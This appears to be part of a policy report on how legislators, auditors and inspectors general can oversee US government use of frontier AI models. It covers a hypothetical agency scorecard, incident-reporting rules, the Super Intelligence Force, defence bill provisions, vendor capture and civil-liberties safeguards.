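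| Time from a test finding to a fix | Dated test reports, and a repeat test by someone other than the developer |
| Incidents reported | A log that includes near misses, and a check on how many incidents staff fail to report |
| Share of uses reviewed by lawyers | A register of uses, with a written opinion on each that names the model and the data |

An allied minister should also ask how many of the important tasks could continue if Washington cut off every American model at once.

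Incidents are the hardest of these to measure, because the people who know about them often have reason to keep quiet. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand that tries to address this. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. Every 90 days, they would also have to certify that their earlier reports were still accurate and complete.

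The companies would have seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour by a model, counted from the day they discovered that the problem was "material". A company that took two months to decide whether a problem was material could still report it on time. An auditor should therefore also ask when an employee first noticed the problem.

### A scorecard for a hypothetical agency

The second column lists scores that an intelligence agency might report for its first full year of using frontier models. The scores look good, but an auditor who examined the records might find the facts in the third column.

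| Measure | Reported score | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Integration lag | 39 days on average | 20 days on the unclassified network, 210 on the secret one |
| Second supplier | 80% of important tasks (32 of 40) | 24 of the 32 backups run on the same cloud as the main model |
| Time to fix | 6 days (median) | The median leaves out 5 of the 25 findings, which are still open, one after 200 days |
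| Incidents | 3, down from 12 the year before | Staff reported only 2 of 10 faults that testers planted |
| Legal review | 95% of uses (190 of 200) | Staff have built another 1,800 agents that nobody registered |

The average lag is low because the agency installed nine models on its unclassified network and only one on its secret network. The analysts with the most sensitive work wait longest, but their wait barely affects the average.

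A short lag can also be a bad sign if the agency achieved it by cutting tests. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that rushing evaluation to meet the Pentagon's 30-day target is self-defeating, because staff come to distrust a model when nobody has worked out where it fails, and then stop using it. An auditor can check for this by counting how many people still use each new model two months after it arrives.

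The figure for second suppliers is accurate, but it covers only cases where a developer fails. If the shared cloud failed, only 8 of the 40 tasks, or 20%, would have a working backup.

Leaving out unfixed findings makes repairs look faster than they are. Including them might barely change the median repair time, since most of the fixes were quick, so the agency should also report the age of its oldest unfixed finding.

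The fall in reported incidents, from 12 to three in a year, may not be an improvement. The testers planted ten harmless faults, such as an answer citing a nonexistent report, and staff reported two of them. If staff report real incidents at the same rate, the three reports represent about 15 incidents. There could also have been 15 the year before, if staff then reported 80% of them. Ten planted faults give only a rough estimate, but without them a minister might have assumed that the agency was having fewer incidents.

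The legal review score depends on what the agency counts as a use. If each unregistered agent counts as a separate use, lawyers have reviewed 190 of 2,000, or less than 10%. Many of the agents probably do harmless office work, so the agency could sort them by risk and send lawyers only the ones that handle personal data or affect operations.

An auditor should ask how long the lawyers had for each review and how often they rejected a target, because the number of reviews doesn't show how careful they were. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Spending even ten minutes on the legal review of each target would have taken about 167 hours, or seven lawyers working for the full 24 hours.

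Some of these figures would help an enemy, who could learn, for example, that a secret network is 210 days behind. The agency could publish a range for each network and give the exact figures to legislators and auditors with clearances. It should at least explain a missed deadline. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had not commented on their status.

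### Who oversees what in the United States

No single body oversees the whole arrangement.

| Overseer | Main power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and agency heads | Can stop a use of AI immediately | Judge their own programmes |
| Inspectors general | Can demand records and interview staff | The president can dismiss them |
| Courts | Can block unlawful acts | Someone has to know about the act and sue |
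| Congress | Writes laws, controls spending and questions officials | Slow, and relies on agencies for secret information |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal policy and advises the president | Has no powers of its own in law |

In NSPM-11, the White House put most of the responsibility on the chain of command. Small Wars Journal notes that commanders at every level remain personally accountable. This makes it clear whom to blame, but a commander can't judge a model without good tests. Kane and Chaudhry object that the White House neither said which office is responsible for assurance nor directed any money to that work. The White House did ask the Pentagon, through the NSA, for standard testing methods, but writing a method takes much less work than testing every new model.

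Other checks are also inside the executive branch. When an agency head keeps a contractor despite the duty to end its contract, the required report goes to the president's science and national security advisers. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), President Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems and made a member of the National Security Council staff its chair. The committee helps write AI policy for national security systems. These officials can settle disputes between agencies, but they work for the president whose policy they are checking.

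Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies who also report to Congress, would be well placed to run the checks in the scorecard because they can see classified records and don't run the AI programmes. But the defence secretary can block some of the Pentagon inspector general's inquiries into intelligence or operational plans, and then has to give Congress the reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, which gives their successors a reason to be cautious.

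Courts can act only on the cases people bring. The Anthropic rulings dealt only with how the government treated a supplier, and the people an agency watches rarely learn enough to sue.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the force and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers.

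*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as members. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Little about its work had become public by early December.

Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so it can't give orders to companies or agencies in its own name. Its members do have powers in their own jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies.

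With such senior members, the force could end the confusion over which agency a developer should deal with. It is much less suitable as an independent check, because Michael negotiated the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic and wrote the case for blacklisting it, so he would be assessing a policy he helped to make. Legislators could ask the force to publish the evidence behind its report, including figures like those in the scorecard, so that people who had no part in the policy can test its conclusions.

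### Congress and the annual defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year, and members attach many other measures to it because it is almost certain to become law. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. One created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on advanced AI.

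On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the committee specified what a system must have to meet the existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". People must be able to supervise the system, step in and shut it down. The system must also keep a record of the data and logic it used to select targets, which investigators could examine after a mistake.

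The committee's draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than bills by several Democratic senators. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

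The Senate committee assigned the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress adds the duties and accepts the cut, the office will have to test less thoroughly or leave some systems out.

In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final defense act. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reported on 9 December that House and Senate negotiators had released their compromise. The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot programme for automated tools that protect the data in AI systems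 and a section on the availability of the test office's annual reports. Negotiators often drop or weaken what a committee approved, so a legislator should check the final wording on incident reports and target records before relying on the earlier drafts.

### Secret rules and early access

Outsiders can't check whether officials are following unpublished rules. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, the review framework is unpublished, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. Officials reply that publishing detailed tests would help enemies and that the rules make AI safer. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, partly supports the second point, describing the two June directives as a turn towards caution with real restraints.

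Publishing the criteria is the best remedy for secret rules, and it needn't reveal the tests themselves. The government could also publish yearly totals of the models it reviewed, delayed and blocked. Such totals would have helped settle the dispute in December over whether officials had held back several models. If parts of the rules must stay secret, legislators and their cleared staff should still be able to read the full text and compare it with a sample of decisions.

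Early access to a model can also give a company an advantage over its competitors. Suppose a large security firm receives a model six weeks before the public so that it can protect its customers. It could use those weeks to build a product that smaller firms can't match, or to win customers by advertising its special access. Developers face a related risk, because officials who examine all their unreleased models could accidentally reveal one developer's plans to another.

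The usual argument for early access, that defenders need a head start on attackers, only supports using it for defence. The government and developers could publish how a company qualifies, limit early use to that purpose, and end the head start on a fixed date. Officials who see unreleased models should have no role in buying from the developers' competitors.

### Pressure on single companies

A government that deals with developers separately can get them to accept terms that none of them wants. A company that refuses a demand may lose its contracts to a rival that accepts, so each has a reason to give in. Secrecy makes this worse, because a company can't tell what its competitors have conceded. In 2026 Anthropic refused a term and lost its Pentagon business, while OpenAI accepted limits on a launch, though it openly disliked them.

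There are good reasons for a government to negotiate with each developer separately. Buyers normally deal with sellers individually, the developers' models differ, and developers that agreed to refuse a demand together might break competition law. Developers also have some bargaining power because there are so few of them.

Common terms for all developers would remove most of the problem. The government could publish a standard agreement on testing, notice and appeals, and negotiate separately only over technical details. Officials should also put any request to delay or restrict a model in writing, because a minister's phone call may be quicker but leaves no record for an auditor to examine. They should keep a log of these requests that congressional committees can read.

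The lack of common terms supports the complaint, reported by Tucker, that the administration's AI strategy is "ad-hoc". Policy has also changed direction. Klare recalls that Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end Biden's measures on advanced AI, and that his July 2025 plan called for removing regulatory barriers, yet by June 2026 he had set up government reviews of new models. In the week before he announced the Super Intelligence Force, Trump also said AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which, as Fortune described it, the industry would effectively police itself.

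The administration can fairly answer that the models changed too. A hands-off policy was much easier to defend before Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could find software flaws. Legislators would do better to criticise how policy is made than the change itself, because companies can adapt to new rules if the rules apply to everyone and come with some notice.

### Capture by suppliers

Officials are "captured" when they come to serve the companies they are supposed to supervise. This can happen without bribery, for example when an agency depends on a developer's engineers to run its systems and on the developer's own reports to learn about risks, while its staff hope for better-paid jobs at the company. Nguyen wants agencies to build enough leverage to guard against capture by a few firms.

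If the government refused to hire anyone who had worked with AI companies, it would have few people who understand the models. Kupor and Sacks, for example, both came from venture capital, which helps them understand the industry but could also make them sympathetic to it. Requiring them to disclose their investments and stay out of decisions that affect those investments would be more sensible than refusing to hire them.

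Competition is another common answer, since an agency with several suppliers can turn one down. But Kane and Chaudhry found that when the Pentagon added suppliers for its classified networks in May 2026, it did not expand its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match. If the same testers have to cover more products, they will rely more on the companies' own test results.

When the government blacklisted Anthropic, a leading supplier, the remaining suppliers gained, and officials who had lost one company had more reason to keep the others happy. The government's willingness to punish Anthropic therefore doesn't prove that its suppliers haven't captured it.

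Independent tests are the best remedy for this danger. The testers need their own budget and computing power, and the right to publish a summary that neither the developer nor the purchasing office can change. A waiting period before officials take jobs with companies they supervised would also help, though too long a period would put off good candidates.

### New powers over citizens

As Anthropic argued about surveillance, AI can give the government new power over people even if no law changes. EPIC criticises the White House for removing the most specific protections against this, which were the Biden-era rules on prohibited and high-impact uses and the minimum risk-management practices that went with them. NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect civil liberties but, according to EPIC, gives them little guidance on how to do so.

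EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens, such as permanent residents. As EPIC emphasises, a presidential memorandum can't take those rights away, but the wording could still do harm if officials copy it into their own rules and an analyst concludes that a permanent resident's messages need no special care.

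Supporters of NSPM-11 can reply that it forbids unlawful surveillance and that existing privacy law still applies. The White House also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. According to Small Wars Journal, the policy should be as consistent as possible, "where appropriate", with a budget office memorandum that requires civilian agencies to assess high-impact uses of AI. Following that memorandum closely would restore part of what EPIC says is missing, but "where appropriate" lets the officials who write the policy decide how closely to follow it.

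The people an agency watches need clear legal limits and an independent reviewer who can examine how the agency used a model, even if no one has complained. Published criteria and common contract terms would do little for these people, since they are not party to any contract. The legal review measure in the scorecard would help the reviewer decide where to look.

### Writing safeguards into law

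Nguyen wants Congress to put the main parts of NSPM-11 into law and lists three things to include in the defence and intelligence bills: the revised rules on autonomous weapons, the assurance and accountability mechanisms (including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance), and money for staff, computing and independent evaluation.

Copying the surveillance clause of NSPM-11 into a statute would achieve little, because the clause bans only "unlawful" surveillance, which is already illegal. Congress would need to settle the disputed cases, such as whether an agency needs a warrant before it uses a model to search location records bought from a data broker. The statute should also protect all "U.S. persons", not only citizens.

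Congress can meet the main objection to legislation, that AI changes too quickly, by putting lasting principles in the statute, such as who decides and who may appeal, and leaving test methods to agencies that update them every year. New government powers, such as the power to delay a model's release, should expire after two or three years unless Congress renews them. Before each vote, the agency would have to show how often it had used the power and what that use had achieved. Expiry dates make less sense for protections, since citizens could lose them because Congress failed to act in time.

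Horowitz warns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets, even when they are law. Legislators can't remove that risk, but they can require regular reports and withhold part of a programme's funding until the reports arrive.
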